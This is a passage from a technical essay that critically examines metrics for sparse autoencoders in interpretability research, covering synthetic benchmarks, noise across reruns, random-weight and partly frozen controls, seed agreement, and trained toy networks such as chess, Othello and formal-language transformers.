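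Synthetic and real tasks also differ in how their concepts are chosen. Chanin drew synthetic tasks at random from the dictionary, so their average score reflects the dictionary as a whole, whereas real tasks cover only concepts that somebody has labelled. At $k = 5$, the 35 tasks in SAEBench can use at most 175 latents, about 1% of an SAE with 16,384. The 113 datasets in sae-probes can use at most 3.4%. If the labelled concepts are mostly common ones that every SAE learns early, the scores won't reflect differences in how well SAEs learn rarer features. Chanin recommends adding more datasets and making them more varied. That would reduce noise, but it would remove this bias only if the new datasets covered concepts unlike those that people usually label.

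Cues that correlate with a label cause a further problem. Suppose a task is to identify which texts are about nurses. Half of them are, 90% of the nurses are women, and half of the other people are women. A latent that tracks gender perfectly and ignores profession would classify 70% of the texts correctly. A latent that fires on 35% of nurses and on nobody else would classify 67.5% correctly. Sparse probing at $k = 1$ would therefore rank an SAE with only the gender latent above an SAE with only the nurse latent.

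The synthetic tasks also have correlated cues, but of a different kind. A feature in a tree fires only if its parent does. Chanin's description suggests that the task uses random samples without the feature as negative examples. If so, and if the parent fires in 2% of samples, a probe could reach about 99% accuracy from the parent's latent alone, even if the SAE had no latent for the feature itself. This may partly explain why almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features.

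In the biographies, by contrast, everyone has a profession, so a latent for the parent concept doesn't help distinguish a nurse from a teacher. The synthetic tasks may measure whether an SAE has found a broad category more than whether it has separated the category's members. They would be closer to real tasks if their negative examples also contained the parent feature.

### Two defences of the synthetic test

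Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their model is a simplification and that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to include. But they argue that it is realistic where it counts, because it reproduces five results from SAEs on language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench although they reconstruct poorly.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on SAEBench.
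- SAE latents are worse classifiers than logistic regression probes.
- A higher L0 improves recall and reduces precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

This counts in the synthetic model's favour, since a badly unrealistic model might have ranked the designs differently. But as support for the metrics it is partly circular, because the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs have good latents on language models and Matching Pursuit SAEs have bad ones came from SAEBench scores. If those scores were wrong, the synthetic model would be reproducing a mistake. The audit adds to this concern, because it used the same synthetic model to argue that two SAEBench scores, SCR and TPP, are unreliable.

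The findings about reconstruction don't have this problem, because measuring reconstruction doesn't require labels or known features. The trade-off between recall and precision is also independent of SAEBench's scores, but it is weak evidence of realism. Almost any detector that fires more often will catch more true cases and raise more false alarms, so even a very unrealistic model would probably show the same trade-off.

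The other defence doesn't require the synthetic data to be realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE design that fails when every feature is a single direction, as SAEs assume, is very unlikely to work on a language model. Similarly, a metric that can't identify the better SAE when features are simple and labels are exact probably won't do so when neither is true.

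That argument also weakens a claim by Bhalla and colleagues, who suggest that many negative findings about SAEs reflect the curved geometry of language models rather than a fault in the SAEs. Curved features can't explain why SAEs fail on synthetic data that has none. Both explanations could be partly right for language models, but the synthetic failures show that curved geometry isn't the only problem.

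The synthetic data is harder than real text in some respects, though. Its features overlap heavily, it strongly encourages absorption, and it lacks structure that could help, such as the persistence of a topic from one token to the next. An SAE or a metric that relied on this structure might fail on SynthSAEBench and work on text, so failure on the benchmark is a good reason to doubt a method but doesn't prove that it will fail on text.

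### How much a pass should change one's mind

A simple calculation shows how these arguments combine. Call a metric valid if it ranks SAEs correctly on language models, and suppose that before any test it has an even chance of being valid. Suppose also that 90% of valid metrics would pass the synthetic test, since it is mostly an easy case, and that 50% of invalid ones would pass too, because they rely on something that holds only in the synthetic data. By Bayes' rule,

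$$P(\text{valid} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.64$$

$$P(\text{valid} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.17$$

So a pass raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.64, while a failure lowers it to 0.17. These pass rates are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Valid metrics that pass | Invalid metrics that pass | Probability valid after a pass | After a failure |
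|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The easy-case defence amounts to the claim that nearly all valid metrics would pass. If only 60% would, because the synthetic data is harder than text in some ways, even a failure is weak evidence that a metric is invalid. How strongly a pass supports a metric depends mainly on how many invalid metrics would also pass. Chanin's either-or rule for passing probably increases that number.

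Repeating the test helps only if the repetitions differ enough. With the original pass rates, four independent passes would raise the probability to 0.91. But passes on four versions of SynthSAEBench with different firing rates wouldn't be independent, because a metric that passes one by relying on single-direction features will probably pass the others in the same way. A pass on data with curved features would be stronger evidence. Bhalla and colleagues built a small dataset of this kind, with known manifolds in 128 dimensions, to study how SAEs represent them. It could also be used to test probing and SCR.

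## Tests on real models that need no known features

Researchers can find some faults in a metric without knowing the true features, by testing for properties that any sound metric must have. For example, if a metric gives very different scores when run twice on the same SAE, at least one score is badly off, whatever the true features are. Chanin's audit includes several such checks, and other researchers have tried the metrics on SAEs or language models with random weights.

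Passing one of these checks is much weaker evidence about a metric than failing it. For example, the sum of an SAE's encoder biases is perfectly repeatable, but it would be useless for choosing an SAE. Failing a check isn't always conclusive either, because most of the checks depend on an assumption, such as that an SAE gets better as it trains.

### Repeating the measurement

Most metrics depend partly on chance, since the program samples texts or latents and trains its probes from random starting points. Chanin computed each score five times on the same 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, so any variation in a score is noise.

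| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |

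The last column applies when someone runs a metric once on each of two SAEs. If one run has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because $s$ is itself an estimate from five runs, the 95% threshold uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose multiplier is 2.78:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

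For sparse probing at $k = 1$, this gives 3.93 × 0.009, or 0.035. The Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents have average scores of 0.756 and 0.722. The difference is 0.034, so a researcher who ran the test once on each would typically see a gap slightly too small to trust.

Averaging several runs helps, though less than the audit suggests. Chanin reports in the appendix that the multiplier drops from 3.93 to about 1.6 with three runs per SAE and 1.0 with five, but the formula printed there gives 2.3 and 1.5. With five runs each, the threshold for sparse probing is therefore about 0.013, well below the gap between the two Gemma Scope SAEs.

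TPP and sparse probing have almost equal standard deviations. As a percentage of the score, TPP's is about 30 times larger because its score is close to zero. Noise matters only relative to the differences one wants to detect, and the smallest difference TPP can reliably detect is larger than its score. A single run therefore could not reliably distinguish this SAE from one that scored zero.

Sae-probes averages its score over 113 datasets, which reduces noise whether or not the tasks measure the right thing. The 0.2% doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of datasets, because every rerun uses the same 113.

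### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and computed the metrics at 28 points during training. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka SAEs, with $k$ (the average number of active latents) set to 50 or 100. A metric that tracks quality should rise as training proceeds. Sae-probes, ordinary sparse probing, autointerp and RAVEL's disentanglement score rose for all four SAEs. TPP rose or fell depending on $N$, the number of latents zeroed. The table gives TPP's change per billion tokens, excluding the first 100 million.

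| SAE | $N = 10$ | $N = 20$ | $N = 50$ | $N = 500$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, $k = 50$ | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 100$ | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.062 |
| Matryoshka, $k = 50$ | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| Matryoshka, $k = 100$ | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

Chanin states in the introduction that TPP gets worse as an SAE trains. That is true when $N$ is 50 or more, but at the standard setting of $N = 10$ the score rose with training for every SAE.

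SCR has the problem at its standard setting as well. At $N = 10$, it fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The steeper slope amounts to a drop of 0.09 over the rest of the run, about three times the smallest reliable difference for SCR. At $N = 50$ and above, SCR fell for all four SAEs.

The slopes show that a partly trained SAE scores better than the same SAE later in training. Chanin concludes that these scores imply an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, which goes slightly too far because the analysis drops the checkpoint from before training.

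Zeroing too many latents could explain the pattern in TPP, as it could explain SCR's reversal on the synthetic panel. Once an SAE represents nearly everything about "dentist" in ten latents, zeroing another 490 mostly lowers the accuracy of the probes for other professions. Early in training, when the information is spread over hundreds of latents, the extra zeroing would still remove information about "dentist". If so, the SAEs do improve during training, and that improvement lowers their TPP scores when $N$ is large.

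One could instead doubt that the SAEs improve with training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that absorption increases with longer training, so a metric that responded mainly to absorption might correctly fall. This is hard to rule out with TPP and SCR alone. For SCR, though, the synthetic panel agrees with the training evidence, since better SAEs also scored lower there when $N$ was large. For TPP at $N = 500$, the evidence conflicts, perhaps partly because of differences in L0. The score fell with training on Gemma-2-2B but rose with GT-MCC on the synthetic panel.

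The metrics that rose during training may not measure quality, because many irrelevant quantities also move steadily in one direction. For example, the distance between an SAE's weights and their starting values generally grows.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

To test how clearly each metric separates SAEs, Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation between one SAE's checkpoints. The ratio was 14 for squared reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes (the next highest of the main scores), and only 1.8 for autointerp. A high ratio doesn't guarantee that a metric ranks the SAEs in the right order. SCR at $N = 10$ had a ratio of at least 3.5, higher than autointerp's, even though its score fell as two of the SAEs trained.

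These four SAEs differ a lot. For a harder and more typical comparison, Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used, from one to four. Chanin trained each of the four variants three times with different seeds, then split the variance of each score into three shares: differences between variants, differences between seeds of one variant, and fluctuation between checkpoints.

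In simulations of pure noise, the variants' share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials. On the real SAEs, it exceeded 0.20 for only seven of the 34 metrics. Four of these are basic statistics: the share of latents that ever fire, explained variance, squared error, and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions. The other three are sae-probes at $k = 1$ and $k = 5$, and RAVEL's disentanglement score.

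RAVEL's place on this list is doubtful. The simulation treats every score as independent, but checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, and separate runs of one variant differ. Even if the variants were equally good, their averages over three seeds would vary, with about a third of the variance between seeds. For RAVEL, variants account for 0.25 of the variance and seeds for 0.26, so the variance between variants is about three times what chance predicts. With so few runs, a ratio that large arises by chance about one time in ten. For sae-probes at $k = 1$, the shares are 0.27 and 0.08, giving a ratio of about ten, which would arise by chance less than one time in 100.

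For SCR and TPP at $N = 10$ and sparse probing at $k = 1$, each of the three seeds gave a different best variant, so a researcher with one run per variant would have reported a winner that depended on the seed. Chance alone produces three different winners 38% of the time, so this result illustrates the problem but is weak proof of it. A metric that is consistent across seeds could still mislead. TPP at $N = 500$ ranked the variants almost identically in all three seeds, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, yet its score fell throughout training.

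A metric that fails to separate these variants could still be valid, because the variants might be equally good. But the failure limits the metric's usefulness, since most papers on SAE design claim improvements of about this size.

### An SAE with random weights

A sound metric should also give a low score to an SAE that has learned nothing. Chanin built such an SAE by replacing the weights of the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE with random numbers and choosing a threshold that kept L0 at about 125. Matching L0 matters because a random SAE that fired too often or too rarely would be easy to detect from its L0 alone.

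| Score | Trained | Random, same L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| Sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.291 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | 0.046 | 0.002 |

All six scores dropped, but the random SAE still did surprisingly well at probing. If guessing scores 0.5, it kept about two thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Each random latent responds to an arbitrary direction in the activations. Among 16,000 of them, some will correlate with almost any concept, and the procedure picks the five that correlate most strongly. One can therefore get an accuracy of roughly 0.75 on these tasks without training the SAE. The random SAE's autointerp score of 0.694 is also no better than the 0.71 that a judge could get by always predicting that the latent won't fire.

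### Partly frozen SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that SAEs with random components match fully trained ones. They report scores of 0.87 for the random-component SAEs against 0.90 for the trained ones on autointerp, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (RAVEL's disentanglement score).

Their SAEs are only partly random. In one version the decoder directions keep their random starting values while the encoder trains normally. In another the encoder weights stay random while the thresholds and the decoder train. In the "soft-frozen" version everything trains, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

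| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, $k = 1$ | Probing, $k = 5$ | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The quoted scores come from different rows. The SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but edits poorly, and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 on editing but is worse at probing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE in all four columns, so a researcher who reported them all could tell it from the baselines.

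The quoted probing scores also use one latent, while Chanin's 0.744 and 0.858 use five. At $k = 5$, the SAE with a frozen encoder scores 0.731 and the trained one 0.849, a gap of 0.118 compared with Chanin's 0.114. Probing uses only the encoder's output, so the two experiments are nearly the same, and their results agree. The SAE with a frozen decoder does better at probing because its encoder was trained on 500 million tokens. Its decoder directions also carry some information about real activations, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance. Purely random directions did slightly worse.

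The soft-frozen SAE is the strongest challenge to the metrics, so it matters how restrictive the limit is. A unit direction that just satisfies it has the form

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $w_0$ is the random start and $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to it. Training can choose $u$ freely, and $u$ supplies $0.6^2$, or 36%, of the squared length. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has a chance of at most about $10^{-315}$ of lying within the allowed region around any of the starting directions. But an SAE doesn't need one latent that close to the feature. Suppose $m$ latents use the same learned part $u$, which points along a feature, and always fire together with equal strength. Their random parts are almost perpendicular and partly average out, so the cosine similarity between their sum and the feature is about

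$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64/m}}$$

One latent reaches 0.6, four reach 0.83, and ten reach 0.92. With 73,728 latents available and 160 active at a time, an SAE could represent many features this way. The probing scores are consistent with this, since going from one latent to five adds 0.128 to the trained SAE's accuracy but only 0.064 to the soft-frozen SAE's. The smaller gain would be expected if the soft-frozen SAE's best latents largely repeated each other.

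Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the limit. The last row below shows their SAE with fully frozen directions, which they drew uniformly at random, as in the other rows.

| Minimum cosine with start | Share of squared length free to change | Explained variance | Probing, $k = 1$ | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
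| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Because the editing score is the average of cause and isolation, an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's margin above that baseline is little more than a quarter of the trained SAE's. Causal editing therefore detects a decoder that has learned nothing, but it hardly distinguishes a decoder with a little freedom from one with complete freedom, even though their explained variance differs by 0.16. Scores from probing with one latent don't track the decoder's freedom at all, and the frozen decoder scores highest of the four versions.

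Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs were significantly better than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the two kinds are equal, because there were only three runs of each. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 on editing, and the frozen SAEs come close to that mainly because none of the SAEs can edit much there.

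These results show that a high score on one metric doesn't guarantee that a dictionary's directions are meaningful. But the paper's own tables contradict the stronger claim that the metrics can't distinguish trained SAEs from random ones.

### Trained SAEs on random transformers

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings. As a negative control, they gave a trained model fresh noise in place of the embedding each time a token occurred.

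They scored 100 latents per SAE with fuzzing, a form of autointerp. A judge reads a description of a latent, then reads passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. On the largest model, SAEs from the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the noise control's scores stayed near chance. Explained variance was also far closer between trained and random models than between either and the control.

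A random transformer still receives real text, and its activations still depend on which token it is reading, so an SAE can find a latent that fires only on one word. A judge given the description "fires on this word" can easily predict when the latent fires. The resulting high score is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model learned anything.

To look for a difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If a share $p_t$ of the total falls on token $t$, the entropy is

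$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The entropy of the tokens a latent fires on, measured in bits, is 0 for a latent that fires on one token and 3 for one that fires equally on eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which is expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. Entropy isn't a measure of quality by itself, because the noise control had consistently high values.

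Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier findings that seem to conflict with theirs. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that autointerp did separate trained from random one-layer transformers. This is compatible with the newer results, in which random versions of the smallest models also scored relatively low and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as models grew. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that concepts in language are already rare and word-like, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare. That seems right, and it suggests that the weakness is greatest where a concept is already visible in single tokens.

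An SAE trained on a random transformer may be a good SAE, so this control differs from an SAE with random weights, which is certainly a bad one. If the random network mostly passes token identities along, single-token latents could accurately describe what it represents, as Heap and colleagues accept. Similar scores for SAEs trained on random and trained transformers show that a high score is not enough to conclude, as people commonly do, that an SAE has uncovered what a model learned. If the latents are accurate in both cases, the similarity would not be a fault in the metric as a measure of SAE quality.

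### Agreement between training runs

The controls so far test metrics, but one can also test the SAEs themselves by training two on the same data from different random initializations. If there is one correct dictionary and both SAEs found it, their latents must match.

Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of such pairs. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% in SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Agreement fell when they added latents or let more of them fire at once, and rose with longer training. Even when they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

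Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting an agreement of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, given suitable design choices. They measure agreement by the average cosine similarity between matched directions, which is GT-MCC with a second SAE in place of the true features. The 0.80 isn't directly comparable with the 30%. If 60% of latents matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but at most 60% would count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule.

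Disagreement between two SAEs limits how accurate both can be. Suppose a latent from each SAE has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the same true feature. Each latent then lies within 26° of the feature, so the two lie within 52° of each other and have a similarity of at least 0.62. If a latent's best match in the other SAE has a similarity below 0.62, the two SAEs can't both have found that feature with a similarity of 0.9 or more.

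Two SAEs that disagree could still both have found real features, because a language model may have far more features than an SAE has latents, and each SAE might learn a different selection. Paulo and Belrose found some evidence for this, since many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 although its partner in the other SAE was unrelated. Low agreement therefore shows that an SAE has not found a complete set of features, but its individual latents may still be real features.

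High agreement between two SAEs trained with different seeds is even weaker evidence, because the training objective can reward the same mistake in both, such as absorbing "pig" and "mammal" in the same way. Comparing seeds only helps catch errors that arise by chance during training.

Two SAEs can also agree because they started from the same weights. Two soft-frozen SAEs with the same starting directions would have a similarity of about 0.64 even if their learned parts had nothing in common, since $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so similar latents in two of those SAEs may partly reflect their initial weights.

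Song and colleagues argue that agreement is still a reliable proxy for recovering the true features, and they tested this on synthetic data. As with the other synthetic tests, the result supports using the proxy on a language model only if SAEs make the same mistakes on the synthetic data as they do on the model. Higher agreement also may not mean better recovery when comparing architectures. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agree across seeds more than TopK SAEs do, even at the same sparsity, but ReLU SAEs had the worst GT-MCC of the five architectures that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested on SynthSAEBench at an L0 of 25.

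## Trained networks in which some features are known

Some networks fall between a synthetic model such as SynthSAEBench and an ordinary language model. Researchers have trained small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) on data whose structure they control. They have also studied one task in a real language model closely enough to know roughly how the model solves it. Such networks can develop redundant copies, curved features and other complications that nobody programmed. But researchers know less about what an SAE should find in them than in a synthetic model, and they generally know less as the network becomes more like an ordinary language model.

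### Networks trained to run a known program

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 small transformers with known algorithms. All but one start from Tracr, which compiles a short program directly into a transformer's weights. Compiled networks are poor stand-ins for trained ones because most of their weights are zero and none of their features are in superposition. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to carry out the same programs.

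A network trained only on the right answers could compute them differently from the program it is meant to follow. Suppose the program first marks every "x" in a text and then computes what share of the characters so far are marked. The researchers assign each step to one component of the network, such as an attention head. During training, they run the network on one text but replace the marking component's output with its output on another text. The network must then give the answer the program would give with the other text's marks. They also replace the outputs of components that have no assigned step and penalise any change in the answer, so that the answer doesn't depend on these components. They trained the main networks until every validation example passed both tests.

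More is known about the computation in these networks than in any other trained network in this section, but they have two limitations for testing SAEs. First, the training ties each step to a component, not to a direction. If a head outputs 16 numbers, the mark for "x" could lie along any direction in that space or occupy several. Gupta and colleagues suggest that one could still check whether some latent's activation follows the step's value, but they didn't try it. Second, they explain that each network performs only one task and so has too few features to show superposition, which is the problem SAEs are meant to solve.

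Using known circuits, the benchmark clearly distinguished two methods for finding which components perform a task (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison without known circuits had been much less clear. One might test SAE metrics in a similar way by training a single network to run hundreds of programs in too few dimensions for each variable to have its own.

### Formal languages

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) controlled only the data and let the network learn its own algorithm. They trained two-layer transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions with each operator written before its operands, and simple English-like sentences. A grammar generates every string, so depending on the language, the researchers know how many brackets are open at each token, how many more expressions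 the string needs, or the token's part of speech. The networks produce valid strings more than 99% of the time, so they must have learned something equivalent to the grammar's rules.

Menon and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 1,024 latents on the output of the first layer. For the arithmetic language, they found a latent that fires exactly when the string needs one more expression. For the English-like language, the TopK SAEs had a latent for each part of speech. For the bracket language, one latent fired when more than about 11 brackets were open, in data where the average was 8.3. This is a real property of the string, but few researchers would have listed it as a true feature in advance.

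To score reconstruction, they ran each network with the SAE's output in place of the real activations and counted how often it still produced valid strings. These are the percentages for TopK SAEs under four ways of normalising the data, averaged over all widths and sparsity levels:

| Language | No normalisation | Input and decoder | Input only | Input and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 49.3 | 3.5 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
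| Arithmetic | 99.9 | 69.1 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| English-like | 92.5 | 50.1 | 80.8 | 0.4 |

SAEs with the ordinary sum penalty reached 33% on arithmetic without normalisation and less than 7% everywhere else. Menon and colleagues also had trouble finding interpretable latents in them. The large difference between the two SAE designs therefore shows up in both reconstruction and interpretability. Menon and colleagues didn't report how well each SAE's latents match the grammar, so we can't tell whether reconstruction also ranks the better SAEs correctly.

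The most useful result for judging metrics came from changing the latents. Menon and colleagues gave the arithmetic network unfinished strings and held the "one more expression" latent at zero, its largest value, or the negative of that value. If the network used this latent to decide when to stop, a high value should have made it stop after one expression. In the examples they print, the strings needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the network produced exactly that many at every setting. Changing the adjective latent in the English-like network likewise had essentially no visible effect on the grammar or parts of speech it generated.

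In this experiment, the second layer received only the SAE's reconstruction, so any information the network used to count had to pass through the SAE. Either other latents also carried the count, or the second layer computed it from the operators and operands. In both cases, the latent is an excellent detector of a variable the task requires, but the network doesn't depend on that latent.

Sparse probing with one latent would give this SAE a perfect score for the count. SCR and TPP remove latents but measure the effect on probes rather than on the network's output, so they could also miss the problem. RAVEL is less likely to miss it because it checks the text the model generates. Menon and colleagues responded by adding a term to the SAE's loss that rewards causal effects. They report that the new latents often had the expected effect, and describe this as a proof of concept.

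### Chess and Othello

Board games offer many more known variables. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two transformers that earlier studies had trained to predict the next move in a game. One was trained on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves, and the other on 16 million human chess games. Their input is only a list of moves, from which anyone can reconstruct the board. The chess network's predicted move is legal 99.8% of the time, which would be difficult without tracking the pieces.

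Karvonen and colleagues listed 768 facts about a chess board, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and 128 similar facts for Othello. They also added strategic facts for chess, such as whether a piece is pinned. They then trained more than 500 SAEs on each network's activations after the sixth layer and scored them in two ways.

**Coverage** looks for a single latent that matches each fact. A latent counts as "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the list of facts, then

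$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(\text{latent } i \text{ at threshold } t,\; g)$$

This resembles GT-F1, except that it starts from each fact and looks for the best latent, whereas GT-F1 starts from each latent.

**Board reconstruction** allows several latents to indicate the same fact. The researchers use 1,000 games to find every latent that indicates some fact with at least 95% precision. In another 1,000 games, they predict that a fact holds whenever any of its latents is on, and compute F1 for the whole board.

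The table gives the best result for the piece positions. The random network has the same architecture but untrained weights.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

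The probes show that the networks represent nearly the whole board and that a linear readout can recover it. The SAEs retain most of this information but seldom represent a fact with a single latent. If the best latent for a chess fact had no false positives, an F1 of 0.48 would mean that it fired on only about a third of the positions where the fact holds. Board reconstruction doesn't reveal this because it combines latents. For example, suppose ten latents each detect a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, with no false positives. The best of them has an F1 of 0.18, but the ten together score 1. Probing with several latents conceals absorption for the same reason.

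Coverage can also mislead because a latent that is always on can score well if the features are common. An Othello game starts with four discs and each move adds one, so the average board over a full game has about 34, or 17 of each colour. An always-on latent would have a recall of 1 and an average precision of about 0.27, for a coverage of up to 0.42. That is higher than the score of any SAE trained on the random network, and fairly close to the best score on the trained one. In chess, each kind of piece is absent from most squares, so an always-on latent would score at most about 0.08. The chess result is therefore more impressive than the Othello result, although their scores are similar.

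Karvonen and colleagues compared coverage and reconstruction with L0 and loss recovered. SAEs did best on both scores near the bend in the curve of loss recovered against L0, where more active latents stop improving the predictions much. This is decent evidence for the common practice of choosing SAEs there, because the scores are based on facts that were not used to train the SAEs.

SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good by L0 and loss recovered, but the wider ones had better coverage and reconstruction scores. Karvonen and colleagues had expected wider SAEs to be better and present this difference as a strength of their scores. However, coverage uses the best latent for each fact, so a wider SAE also has more chances to match a fact by luck. Testing wide and narrow SAEs on the random network would show how much of the gain comes from these extra chances.

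The scores also differed on training methods. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, recovered more of the loss than standard SAEs with p-annealing, but the two had similar coverage. P-annealing gradually changes the sum penalty during training until it resembles a count of active latents. It is hard to say which score was right, because loss recovered reflects everything the network uses, while coverage reflects only the listed facts.

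Karvonen and colleagues say that their scores apply only to these two games and depend on which facts they chose to list. Karvonen and several colleagues soon moved on to SAEBench, which is more relevant to language but leaves out board games, where researchers could have tested its own scores. Sparse probing, TPP and SCR would all work on chess positions, so a researcher could calculate them for the existing SAEs and compare the rankings with coverage on a separate set of facts.

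### Supervised dictionaries for one task in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, moved to an ordinary language model but set aside most of its features. They studied how GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues had earlier identified 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for this behavior. Some detect which name occurs twice, and others use this information to direct attention away from that name, so that the model outputs the other one.

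Makelov and colleagues used this knowledge to construct a dictionary without an SAE:

1. They described each sentence by the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and which of the two comes first.
2. They recorded the activations of the 26 heads on 20,000 sentences.
3. For each value of each attribute, they averaged the activations of all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. With $a$ as the activation of one head, Mary's vector is

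$$u_{\text{IO = Mary}} = \text{mean}(a \mid \text{IO = Mary}) - \text{mean}(a)$$

4. They reconstructed each activation by adding three vectors to the overall average:

$$\hat{a} = \text{mean}(a) + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

5. To change Mary to Mike, they subtracted Mary's vector from the activation and added Mike's.

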